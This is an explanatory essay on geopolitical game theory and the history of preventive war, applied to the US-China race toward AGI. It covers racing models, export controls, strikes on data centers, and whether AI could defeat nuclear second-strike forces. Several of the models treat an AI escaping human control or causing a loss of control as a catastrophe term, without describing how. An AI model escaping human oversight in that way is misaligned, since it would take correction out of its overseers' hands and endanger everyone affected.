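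But that state waits only because it would lose its 40 percent if it fought and failed. Sabotaging a data center might risk less. If the state could keep its 40 percent whether or not the attack succeeded, attacking would be worth 6.5 and waiting only 4.6. So a limited attack can still be attractive even when nuclear weapons make a full-scale war pointless.

The reassurance has other gaps. Fearon's argument is mostly about invasion and coercion over vital interests, while the Communist Party may worry just as much about losing control at home. Fearon himself expects AGI to make it much easier to spread distrust and undermine governments. Rendall and colleagues also object that he seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of, and they argue that this does not make it improbable.

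Rendall and colleagues' doubts about preventive war fit the model well. Leaders who don't believe in superintelligence expect only a small shift in power, and because both sides have nuclear weapons, an attacker would risk heavy losses. Rendall and colleagues add that an attack might not eliminate the rival's AI program. They also cite the argument that espionage could quickly erase any lead, which would make the shift smaller or shorter. On today's evidence, these are good reasons to expect peace.

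The nuclear reason is weaker than it looks, though, because a limited attack would bring only a risk of nuclear war. Suppose a state would lose the whole stake of 10 if it were destroyed. An attack with a 5 percent risk of that outcome would have an expected loss of only 0.5, the same as the cost of war assumed in the example. The risk would have to exceed 40 percent to deter a state that expected to lose everything by waiting. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point with the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war rather than let its rival gain an advantage.

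### Preemption and the limits of the models

A preemptive attack follows the same basic logic on a much shorter timescale. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. The same dilemma appears in game-theoretic models of the AI race. Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack first.

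Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been enough to start a war. Europe's powers had the same weapons before July 1914 and had stayed at peace. He thinks a first-strike advantage mainly makes other disputes harder to settle by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep. AI that could find hidden missiles or disable command systems would have this effect in a crisis over Taiwan, even if neither government had planned to attack.

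He is similarly cautious about preventive war. Fear of Russia's growing power made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but he does not think it caused the war by itself. His models also treat each state as a single rational actor. Powell sketches an alternative in which a ruling faction fights because victory would help it stay in power, even though a deal would be better for the country.

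Powell describes one more route to war, in which a state attacks because deterring its rival forever would cost more than fighting. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. The AI race does not fit this pattern well so far. It is very expensive, but private companies pay for most of the American effort and hope to profit from it.

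Fearon also shows that a rising state may gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because this makes its rival less likely to attack. European powers once did something similar when a state that had gained territory let the others make gains of their own. The closest equivalent in AI would be sharing computing power or access to the best models. The United States currently does the opposite by restricting China's access to the chips it would need to keep up.

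### Trade expectations theory

Cutting a country off from chips or minerals can cause the decline it fears, which links the contest over supply chains to the theory of preventive war. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, has done the most to explain this link.

One old view is that trade prevents war because fighting would interrupt it. The opposing view is that dependence on trade makes a state vulnerable, and so more willing to fight for control of what it needs. In his trade expectations theory, Copeland argued in the 1990s that both can be true, depending on whether the state expects the trade to continue. A dependent state has a strong reason to keep the peace while it does, but if it expects its suppliers to cut it off, it has reason for alarm, and perhaps for attacking before it grows weaker. The best-known example is Japan's decision to go to war in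 1941, after the United States had stopped selling it oil.

Suppose continued trade would be worth 10 to a state and a cutoff would be worth −20, because its factories could not quickly adapt. If the state thinks there is a 90 percent chance trade will continue, the relationship has an expected value of 7. At 50 percent, the expected value is −5. Lower expectations of future trade can therefore turn the relationship from an asset into a threat, even if current trade stays the same. A state that trades little would have much less to gain or lose.

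Copeland (2022) wrote *When Trade Leads to War* soon after Beijing escalated its threats against Taiwan in response to Nancy Pelosi's visit. He saw those threats, and Russia's threats over Ukraine, as signs that economic interdependence has limits as a force for peace.

The theory rests on a commitment problem. An exporter can reassure its customer by promising to keep selling, but it can't bind itself to do so. Washington might offer China a steady supply of AI chips, and a later president could withdraw the offer. Beijing could do the same with rare-earth magnets. The promise is even less believable if the exporter expects to grow stronger or to need less from its customer.

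Fearon argues that the United States fought the 1991 Gulf War because it feared the bargaining power Iraq would gain from controlling so much oil, not because it feared that Iraq would invade the United States. Washington might think about Taiwan's chip factories in much the same way. If China controlled them, it could extract concessions without threatening American territory.

Powell finds that states bargaining over a source of power can usually avoid war if they can transfer it in small pieces. Washington can license chips in batches, ask for something in return each time and stop if relations deteriorate. Control of Taiwan's factories could not change hands so gradually. Chip sales are therefore a much more promising subject for negotiation than Taiwan.

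### Expectations in the current rivalry

If Copeland is right, the risk of war is greater when a state depends heavily on foreign supplies and has little hope that they will continue. Both conditions apply to China's chip supply to some extent. China still needs foreign hardware for its best models, and the November 2026 rule on rented chips has given it another reason to expect less access.

China's behavior so far does not look desperate, however. In 2025, Beijing told its largest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips. A government terrified of losing access to those chips would be unlikely to do that. China seems to be accepting slower progress now to depend less on the United States later. The theory implies that this should eventually make war less likely, though China remains exposed until its own chips are good enough.

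Beijing's wish for a longer truce also makes sense under this theory. The key factor is how long each side expects trade to last, and a two-month extension does little to improve those expectations. Before Xi's visit to Washington, a guest on the Trivium China Podcast described relations as an unstable equilibrium that would snap back to something much more contentious. Relations hadn't snapped back by early December, but officials who shared this view would have prepared for it.

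The theory is hard to test because expectations are hard to observe. Historians usually learn what leaders expected from documents that governments release decades later, and knowing that a war broke out may lead them to read too much pessimism into those documents. Economists can estimate trade expectations without waiting for archives to open. In *Trade War and Peace*, Alessandria, Khan and colleagues use a model of firms' decisions to export to estimate how expectations about US tariffs on China changed around the trade war. But exporters' expectations may be very different from Xi's, and tariffs are a much milder threat than a cutoff of chips.

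Advanced AI could worsen trade expectations even if neither government changed its policy. If it ended American companies' need for Chinese magnets and minerals, Beijing would have reason to expect tighter chip controls while it was also falling behind.

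## Game models of the AI race

Bargaining theory explains why a country that is falling behind might attack. Game models of the AI race mostly deal with an earlier decision, whether to race at all. In these models, each country chooses between a few options and receives a payoff, a number for how good the outcome is for it. Two countries can end up racing even if both would rather go slowly, as long as the prize for winning is large compared with the danger. Researchers disagree about what happens when the danger is large, mainly because they make different assumptions about whether one country can reduce it by holding back alone.

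### A race that neither side wants

Suppose that countries A and B each decide whether to race toward AGI or hold back. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, devised in 1950. Promising to hold back would not help, because each country would gain by breaking the promise. Unlike in a commitment problem, neither would have to grow stronger before it could gain by doing so.

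This version leaves out the danger of the AI itself. Suppose that each country that races imposes an expected loss of e on both, because its hurried AI might escape human control. A lone racer now gets 4 − e and its rival 1 − e, and if both race, each gets 2 − 2e. Racing changes a country's payoff by 1 − e whatever its rival does, so a country should race if e is below 1 and hold back if e is above 1. If a disaster would reduce each country's payoff by 20, a country should hold back once its racing adds more than 5 percentage points to the risk.

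The result changes if the loss is the same whether one country races or both do. If B is racing, A suffers the loss either way, so it gets 2 − e by racing and only 1 − e by holding back. A should therefore hold back only if it expects B to do the same, however large e is.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes this kind of shared loss. In its model, two identical countries each choose a baseline speed or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One country is certain to develop AGI first and receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B, from using the technology later. They have equal chances of coming first if they choose the same speed, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers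 loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, so its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If the gain is less than c, it is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one in which both countries go slowly and one in which both accelerate. Both prefer the slow outcome, but each will accelerate if it expects the other to.

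Suppose winning is worth 10 (A), losing is worth 2 (B), and the slower country has a 25 percent chance of winning (x). Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent, a gain of 0.25 × 8 = 2. Both countries accelerate if the expected cost, c, is 1, and both can hold back if it is 3. The gain cannot exceed half of A − B, because x cannot fall below zero. An expected cost of half the winner's advantage is therefore enough to make mutual restraint stable, however much racing improves the odds.

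The size of B also matters. A country that can cheaply copy the winner's AI loses less by coming second, so distillation would make restraint easier in this model. The American campaign against distillation would increase the reward for racing.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments agree on the danger. In this example, if one government put c at 1 and the other put it at 3, the first would accelerate whatever the second did. The second would then do better to accelerate too, so one complacent government is enough to start the race.

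### Repeated choices and verification

Countries can change speed as AI develops, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive. The countries then collect interim returns, such as the benefits of better AI that falls short of AGI, and play again. If they have to keep the same speed throughout, restraint is stable when

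((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F,

where C is a country's interim return when both go slowly and F is its return when it alone accelerates. Even in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma, restraint can hold if slower research pays better in the meantime. At present it probably doesn't, because customers pay for the best models.

Restraint is easier if each country can respond to what the other does. In one version, both go slowly until one accelerates, then both race until AGI arrives. If AGI is far enough away, restraint then only requires that both countries earn more per round by going slowly together than by racing together. This condition is much more plausible, since two racing countries spend a lot of money just to cancel out each other's efforts.

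The table below shows each country's expected total payoff, using the same values as before, with c set to 1. In each round without AGI, a country earns 1 if both hold back, 0.5 if both race and 1.5 if it races alone.

| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Both hold back | Cheat and get caught after one round | Cheat and never get caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.0 | 10.6 | 20.5 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
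| 70% | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.6 |

With these numbers, cheating is always the better strategy if nobody can detect it. If the rival notices after one round, cheating is better only when AGI has more than a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, because the cheater then has little future cooperation to lose. A round is in effect the time it takes to notice cheating and respond, so faster verification would keep restraint stable for longer.

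RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* reports a newer model, by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, in which countries can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. They also find that verification becomes less effective as AGI appears close. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but a country that cheats to reach AGI first will stop only if it expects to be caught. Near the end of the race, the only remaining deterrent may be an arrangement that makes a country's treatment after AGI depend on how it behaved before. This raises the same commitment problem, because the winner would have to keep its promise when it was strongest.

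### Unequal rivals

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the race between the United States and China and allows one country to be ahead. It assumes that racing toward superintelligence carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and that pausing carries none.

In a simplified version with equal rivals, each country chooses to race or pause. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A country wins half the time if both make the same choice and 80 percent of the time if it races alone. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe, in which case both countries get −k instead. Against a rival that pauses, the expected payoff is 0.5 from pausing and 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15k) from racing. Against a rival that races, it is 0.2 − 0.12k from pausing and 0.425 − 0.15k from racing.

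A country should therefore race if k is below 1.5 and pause if k is above 7.5, whatever its rival does. Between those values, it should pause only if it trusts its rival to pause too. Many people would say that human extinction is far more than 7.5 times as bad as winning is good. A government that expected a catastrophe to be recoverable might set k below 1.5.

When one country is well ahead, Roussel and colleagues find another possible outcome, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Suppose the leader wins 80 percent of the time if both make the same choice, 95 percent if it races alone and 60 percent if only the laggard races. The leader should pause if k is above about 0.9, whatever the laggard does. The laggard should race against a paused leader if k is below about 2.3.

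By this logic, the United States has more reason to pause than China does. But Trump has said he will not slow American AI down, so his administration may see less danger in racing than Roussel and colleagues do, or more value in winning. It may also think the lead is too small to survive a pause. That worry fits the model, in which racing is most tempting when the rivals are nearly level.

Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive. Rapid progress could therefore encourage racing by making superintelligence look attainable, unless it also increased fear of the technology. They argue that this fear is already growing, and cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which conducted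 the polling and has called for a ban, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the result. American public opinion is only a rough guide to how either government sees the danger.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is fairly hopeful because a large enough danger eventually stops the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a country that waits does not reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect its decision to go ahead. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because holding back preserves the peace as long as the rival can retaliate. If a nuclear first strike has a 50 percent chance of disarming the rival, and the cost of the strike itself is negligible, striking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than the damage from retaliation. At 10 percent, the prize must be worth more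 than nine times the damage.

Whether one country's restraint would make the world safer depends on where the danger comes from. If both countries would deploy AI systems with an independent 15 percent chance of disaster, the combined risk would be about 28 percent, and one country could cut it nearly in half by stopping. But if the first superintelligence would determine the outcome for both countries, a country that paused might only let a more reckless rival build it. A government that believed this would keep racing even if it feared the result.

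### Sabotage and preemptive strikes

A country can also try to win by slowing its rival down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes this option in a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both sabotage in equilibrium. The game has the same structure as the 3, 4, 1, 2 game above, with sabotage in place of racing. Its outcome is bleaker than that of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal in which the threat of sabotage is supposed to deter a race for dominance.

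Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilizing new weapons that come with an AGI breakthrough, followed by repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition more intense and less stable. The result changes only when Root includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to others. These risks could make it worthwhile for the two countries to cooperate on keeping the technology from spreading.

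Repetition makes things worse, which is surprising because it usually helps rivals cooperate by giving them something to lose later. This is probably because a country with a wonder weapon would no longer have to fear punishment. Abraham and colleagues' model behaves similarly when AGI is close.

Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have sabotaged the other's AI laboratories. They may be doing so in secret, but real sabotage probably also carries risks that a one-shot game leaves out, such as retaliation against other industries or a wider war.

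### Breakwater

RAND has also developed a game called Breakwater about when competitors would take preventive action to slow a rival's AI, including cyberattacks and military force. Because it is played by people, researchers can use it to study beliefs that computer modelers normally have to assume. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes the team's aims as learning how beliefs about the path and timing of AI progress affect players' strategies and risk tolerance, and what stabilizes or destabilizes the competition.

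RAND had only begun playing Breakwater when it published the paper in April 2026, and it calls the results initial observations and hypotheses. Researchers can use early plays to find motives or misunderstandings that a two-by-two table would miss, but not to estimate how often real governments would attack, because the players know their mistakes won't kill anyone.

### Whose payoffs?

The models are most useful for showing which assumptions produce a race. A large prize for coming first, little expected harm from a disaster, undetectable cheating and a belief that the rival will race anyway all push countries toward racing. But researchers choose the payoffs in a model, while governments act on their own beliefs about what the payoffs are. Karl Mueller, a political scientist interviewed in RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), says it is dangerous to see AI as a winner-takes-all race in which one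 country will inevitably use the technology to dominate the world. His co-author David Frelinger adds that expectations about the future leave a lot of room for misunderstanding. If officials concluded from these models that racing was inevitable, they might race because they expected their rivals to have concluded the same thing.

Most of the models also treat each country as a single player. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the pace of development, but companies in both countries are racing domestic rivals as well as foreign ones. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not reduce that domestic competition unless both governments could control their own developers. Companies' payoffs also differ from their governments'. In the first game, a company that gained 1 from racing but bore only a tenth of the loss would keep racing until e reached 10, well past the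 point where its government would want it to stop.

Sytsma and Moon's model partly deals with this by letting each government first decide how closely to oversee its own AI industry. They conclude that a government cannot prove to a rival that it is holding back if it cannot see what its own companies are doing. RAND therefore recommends treating licensing, audits and registers of computing power as part of national security. Both countries would need such oversight, so whether restraint is possible depends on the country that has more to lose from transparency.

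## Historical cases of preventive attack, restraint and embargo

History offers some evidence of what governments do when they expect a rival to overtake them. Several have attacked rivals that had no nuclear weapons, and the most recent target was Iran. Washington and Moscow each considered a preventive attack on a rival that already had the bomb, and both decided against it. The most troubling precedent is Japan, which attacked the far stronger United States in 1941 after losing its oil supply.

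The best-known count, by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, lists 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them ended in war. The count doesn't show how often declining states attack, because it includes wars that the rising state started and wars that had other causes. Both of his cases that began after 1945 stayed peaceful.

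### Burdette and Demelash's framework

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states into a preventive war. Their RAND framework has four variables:

1. The expected shift in power. The pressure to attack is greatest when a state expects a large shift that would leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival. AGI could cause one if it improved itself very quickly. If it spread slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that was behind would have time to catch up.
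2. How well force would work. An attack is more tempting if AGI depends on a few huge data centers than if developers can spread the work across many protected sites.
3. What force would cost. The cost includes the risk of a general war, which could ruin the attacker just as surely as losing the race.
4. Whether conflict looks inevitable. A state has less to lose by attacking if it expects its rival to attack later, or to make extreme demands once it is stronger.

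In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes an account of when an attack is most likely. Leaders would have to believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. An attack becomes more likely still if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to develop AGI to keep its advantage.

Burdette and Demelash think the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They consider a state more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one, and they repeat this judgment in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. This makes sense, because a state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might expect to win with few losses. A state that was behind would have to attack a stronger opponent while guessing about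 a system that did not exist yet.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a wide range of estimates for how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, at the high end.

Clark sees a dilemma because the framework depends on what leaders believe. Officials need to understand how powerful AI could become, but convincing them of this could make an attack more likely.

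### The American monopoly and China's first bomb

The closest precedent for an AGI monopoly is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Some prominent Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union while the advantage lasted, but President Truman did not. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could probably have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. American officials also thought the monopoly would last longer than it did. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviets had tested their first bomb, the CIA estimated that they would most likely not have one until mid-1953.

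American leaders came closer to attacking China's nuclear program. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) cites an adviser's recollection that President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. Kennedy mused about sending an unmarked plane to destroy the facilities. His officials began planning air attacks, discussed a possible commando raid with Taiwan's government, and sought Soviet help, which Moscow refused.

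They did much of this before anyone had thoroughly analyzed what a Chinese bomb would change. When Robert Johnson of the State Department did so in 1963, he concluded that a bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia. Even with intercontinental missiles, he found, China would remain far weaker than the United States, and American policy did not need to change, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017).

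McCone (1964), *Memorandum for the Record*, is the CIA director's account of a lunch of President Johnson's top advisers on September 15, 1964. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that a Chinese nuclear test was inevitable and that he knew of no political action he would take if he learned the date. The advisers decided that letting China test was better than an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and the president agreed.

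Two days later, government planners debated the question again, according to a White House aide's summary, which the State Department later published alongside McCone's memo. Henry Rowen of the Defense Department thought that a limited air attack with conventional bombs could destroy the two key facilities and delay the program by two to five years. He conceded that China would not be very dangerous at first, but warned that it could have crude intercontinental missiles within 15 years. Robert Johnson replied that a single attack would only delay the program and that repeating it two or three times would be very hard. Others worried about the precedent, since Egypt might feel freer to bomb Israel's nuclear facilities.

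China tested its bomb on October 16. The bomb used enriched uranium, but American analysts had expected plutonium, so a strike based on their assumptions might have missed the most important material. Both men were partly right. China tested a missile that could reach the United States in 1980, almost exactly when Rowen had predicted, but the United States remained much stronger and the two countries were by then on good terms.

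Burr and Richelson give several reasons for American restraint toward China in 1964, including the Soviet refusal to help, the coming presidential election and Johnson's wish to keep China out of the Vietnam War. Fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation cannot have been one, because China had no bomb. The danger was also years away, which probably helped because it gave skeptics time to make their case.

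### The Soviet Union in 1969

Five years later, the roles had reversed. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a border island in March 1969. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration signaled that it opposed an attack. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met in September, and border talks began in October.

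By then China had a small nuclear arsenal, and Soviet leaders could not be sure of destroying all of it. They also risked a long land war against a country with about three times their population. Historians disagree about whether Moscow was seriously considering an attack or only trying to frighten Beijing into negotiating. If it was a bluff, the case provides little evidence about what restrains a government that wants to attack.

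### Israel, Iraq and Iran

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it started up. Israeli leaders believed that an Iraqi bomb would threaten their country's survival. The program depended heavily on one building that aircraft could destroy, and Iraq, already at war with Iran, could do little in response.

The attack destroyed the reactor but may have made Iraq more determined to get a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, argues that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a large secret program. That program continued until Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and inspectors dismantled it.

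Iran had learned from Osirak and spread its facilities out, burying some of them. Israel attacked in June 2025, and the United States joined on June 22 by bombing the three main nuclear sites. Trump said the attack had obliterated Iran's enrichment facilities. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that it had set Iran's nuclear program back a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

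On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran. They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck nuclear sites again. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In March, the IAEA's director said that much of the uranium was probably still in tunnels near Isfahan. These events supported Robert Johnson's 1964 objection, since the attackers had struck again after eight months and the bombing still had not dealt with the uranium.

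The table compares these cases, along with Japan's attack in 1941, using Burdette and Demelash's variables. The entries are rough judgments about what leaders considering an attack believed at the time.

| Case | Feared shift in power | Expected effect of force | Main cost | Did conflict look inevitable? | Target's nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China, 1963–64 (no attack) | Small at first, larger after 15 years | Delay of 2–5 years | A wider war in Asia | No | None until October 1964 |
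| Soviet Union and China, 1969 (no attack) | Gradual growth of China's arsenal | Uncertain | Nuclear retaliation, a long land war | Possibly | Small arsenal |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 (attack) | A threat to Israel's survival | Loss of Iraq's main reactor | Condemnation abroad | Mostly | None |
| US, Israel and Iran, 2025 and 2026 (attacks) | A threat to Israel's survival | Delay, and in 2026 perhaps a new government | Missile attacks, lost oil exports | Mostly, for Israel | None |
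| Japan and US, 1941 (attack) | Very large within three years | Time to seize oil fields | War with a much larger economy | Mostly | None existed |

China in 1969 was the only target that could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Governments that attacked also tended to see a larger threat than those that held back, and to be more certain that conflict was coming. There are too few cases to separate the effect of nuclear weapons from the effects of these beliefs.

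Delays like those that past attacks caused would matter more in AI than they did in nuclear weapons. A country that gets the bomb a year or two late loses little, but the American lead in AI is only about four to eight months, so a strike that stopped American progress for six months could erase most of it. Such a strike would be harder to carry out, though, because American developers use many data centers and can keep copies of their models elsewhere. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the Perry World House collection, thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively.

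### Japan in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought most of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, so Japan needed American permission to pay for oil. Some historians think that he meant to let some sales through and that officials below him turned the freeze into a complete ban. Japan received no American oil after the beginning of August.

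Each month that Japan waited to go to war left it with less oil and a stronger opponent. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that Japan's oil would last about two years, or 18 months if it went to war. The navy was burning 400 tons an hour. Japan's fleet was about 70 percent as large as the American one in late 1941, but Japanese planners expected this to fall to about 30 percent by 1944 because the United States was building so many ships.

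Japanese leaders planned to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, cripple the American fleet at Pearl Harbor so that it could not interfere, and hold out until Washington accepted a settlement. They did not expect to conquer the United States. They could have kept the peace by withdrawing from China, as the United States demanded, but they considered that worse than a war they would probably lose.

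Their reasoning closely fits the theory of preventive war. It also shows that a much stronger country cannot rely on its strength to deter a desperate one. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

China's position today is much better than Japan's was. A chip cutoff would hurt China more slowly than the oil embargo hurt Japan, because chips keep working for years while oil is used up. China already makes many of its own AI chips and has leverage over the United States through rare earths, whereas Japan produced very little oil and had no comparable leverage. Taiwan's chip factories would also be much harder to capture and run than the oil fields Japan hoped to seize. Above all, China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so a Chinese attack could lead to national destruction within hours.

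Time pressure is the similarity that should worry Washington. Export controls would most closely repeat 1941 if they tightened quickly while Beijing believed that a decisive American breakthrough was a year or two away. The confusion over Roosevelt's freeze is also relevant to the November 2026 rule on rented chips. Because officials decide on each license under that rule, they could turn a partial restriction into a near-ban without the president choosing one.

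### The data-center strikes of March 2026

Data centers have become targets in war. In the first days of March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed this in a statement reported by Reuters, describing structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Customers in the region lost access to cloud services.

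The strikes show that cheap drones can disable a large commercial data center and that civilian ownership doesn't protect it. They also bear out Mueller's warning, published six months earlier, that countries might attack AI facilities in wars that had nothing to do with AI, such as a war over Taiwan.

Iran's attacks on cloud facilities in the Emirates and Bahrain are poor evidence that a state would attack a nuclear power to stop its AI program. Iran was already under heavy attack, so it was not deciding whether to start a war. Neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, and both are within easy range of Iranian drones. The damaged sites provided ordinary cloud services to the region, and destroying them would not have noticeably slowed American AI development.

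However, nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack on a country that has them. In June 2025, Ukraine used drones it had smuggled into Russia to destroy long-range bombers, some of which could carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which shows that a nuclear power may not use them even after a damaging conventional attack. The two countries had already been at war for more than three years, though, so Ukraine's attack too was not a decision to start a conflict.

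Mueller thinks that nuclear weapons strongly discourage a large attack on American or Chinese AI infrastructure, but that some subtle or limited attacks would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. Nobody can be sure in advance which attacks would provoke one. A cyberattack or sabotage might also take so few resources that a state would try it even with a poor chance of success, particularly if it expected to escape blame. Attacks small enough to hide will often do less damage, though, so the safest options for an attacker may also be the least useful.

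### What a few famous cases can show

The historical record is too small to give a reliable probability of preventive attack. Suppose that American leaders in the early 1950s and Soviet leaders in 1969 each had a one-in-three chance of attacking their nuclear-armed rival. There would still have been a 44 percent chance that neither attacked. The peaceful outcome of both cases therefore doesn't show that the risk was acceptably low.

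The cases are also the ones people remember, and an attack is much easier to remember than a decision not to attack. Historians did not document Kennedy's interest in striking China until 1988, according to Burr and Richelson, and one official's account of it stayed secret until 1994. Other governments have probably considered attacks and left no public record, in which case the well-known cases make preventive attacks look more common than they are. Successful sabotage can also stay secret, which would make them look less common.

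More importantly, AI differs from anything in these cases. A nuclear weapons program has one main purpose, a limited number of sites and a government in charge. Private companies are building AI for hundreds of millions of customers, and much of the work that could lead to AGI looks the same as ordinary product development. A rival would therefore find it harder to decide when to attack and what to hit.

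China could also benefit from American progress, whereas Israel could not have benefited from an Iraqi bomb. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy what they learned and try to put it to better use. Beijing might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Either would weaken the case for an attack, but that doubt might not last if the US government took over the leading laboratories.

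## Technical assessments of whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if some would survive it, and one country's lead in AI might make the survival of another's weapons less certain. Most specialists expect AI to make nuclear forces easier to find, but they doubt it could make a government confident of destroying all of them. They are less sure about cyberattacks on command systems, and about how a government would behave if it merely feared it was becoming vulnerable.

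### Aschenbrenner's claim

Much of the current debate goes back to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that superintelligence would probably let a country destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it. In his account, better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thought a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved itself rapidly.

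His main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated a large Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The war is a poor guide to nuclear deterrence because the coalition could win without finding every Iraqi weapon. Its aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers for weeks, but a study commissioned by the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed any.

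### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, each with one single-warhead missile, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. On average, five launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6 percent.

The last column of the table adds a missile defense that stops 80 percent of the missiles from surviving launchers.

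| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that no warhead gets through the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

A first strike has to destroy nearly every launcher to prevent retaliation, but even a mediocre missile defense helps the attacker a great deal because, as *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes, it only has to stop the missiles that survive the strike.

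Real failures would probably not be independent, because one flaw in the tracking software could hide many launchers at once. In the extreme case, there is a 95 percent chance that the system works perfectly and no launchers survive, and a 5 percent chance that it fails completely and all 100 survive. The average is still five survivors, but correlated failures make both total success and total failure more likely. The attacker could not easily tell which to expect, because it could not rehearse against the real target.

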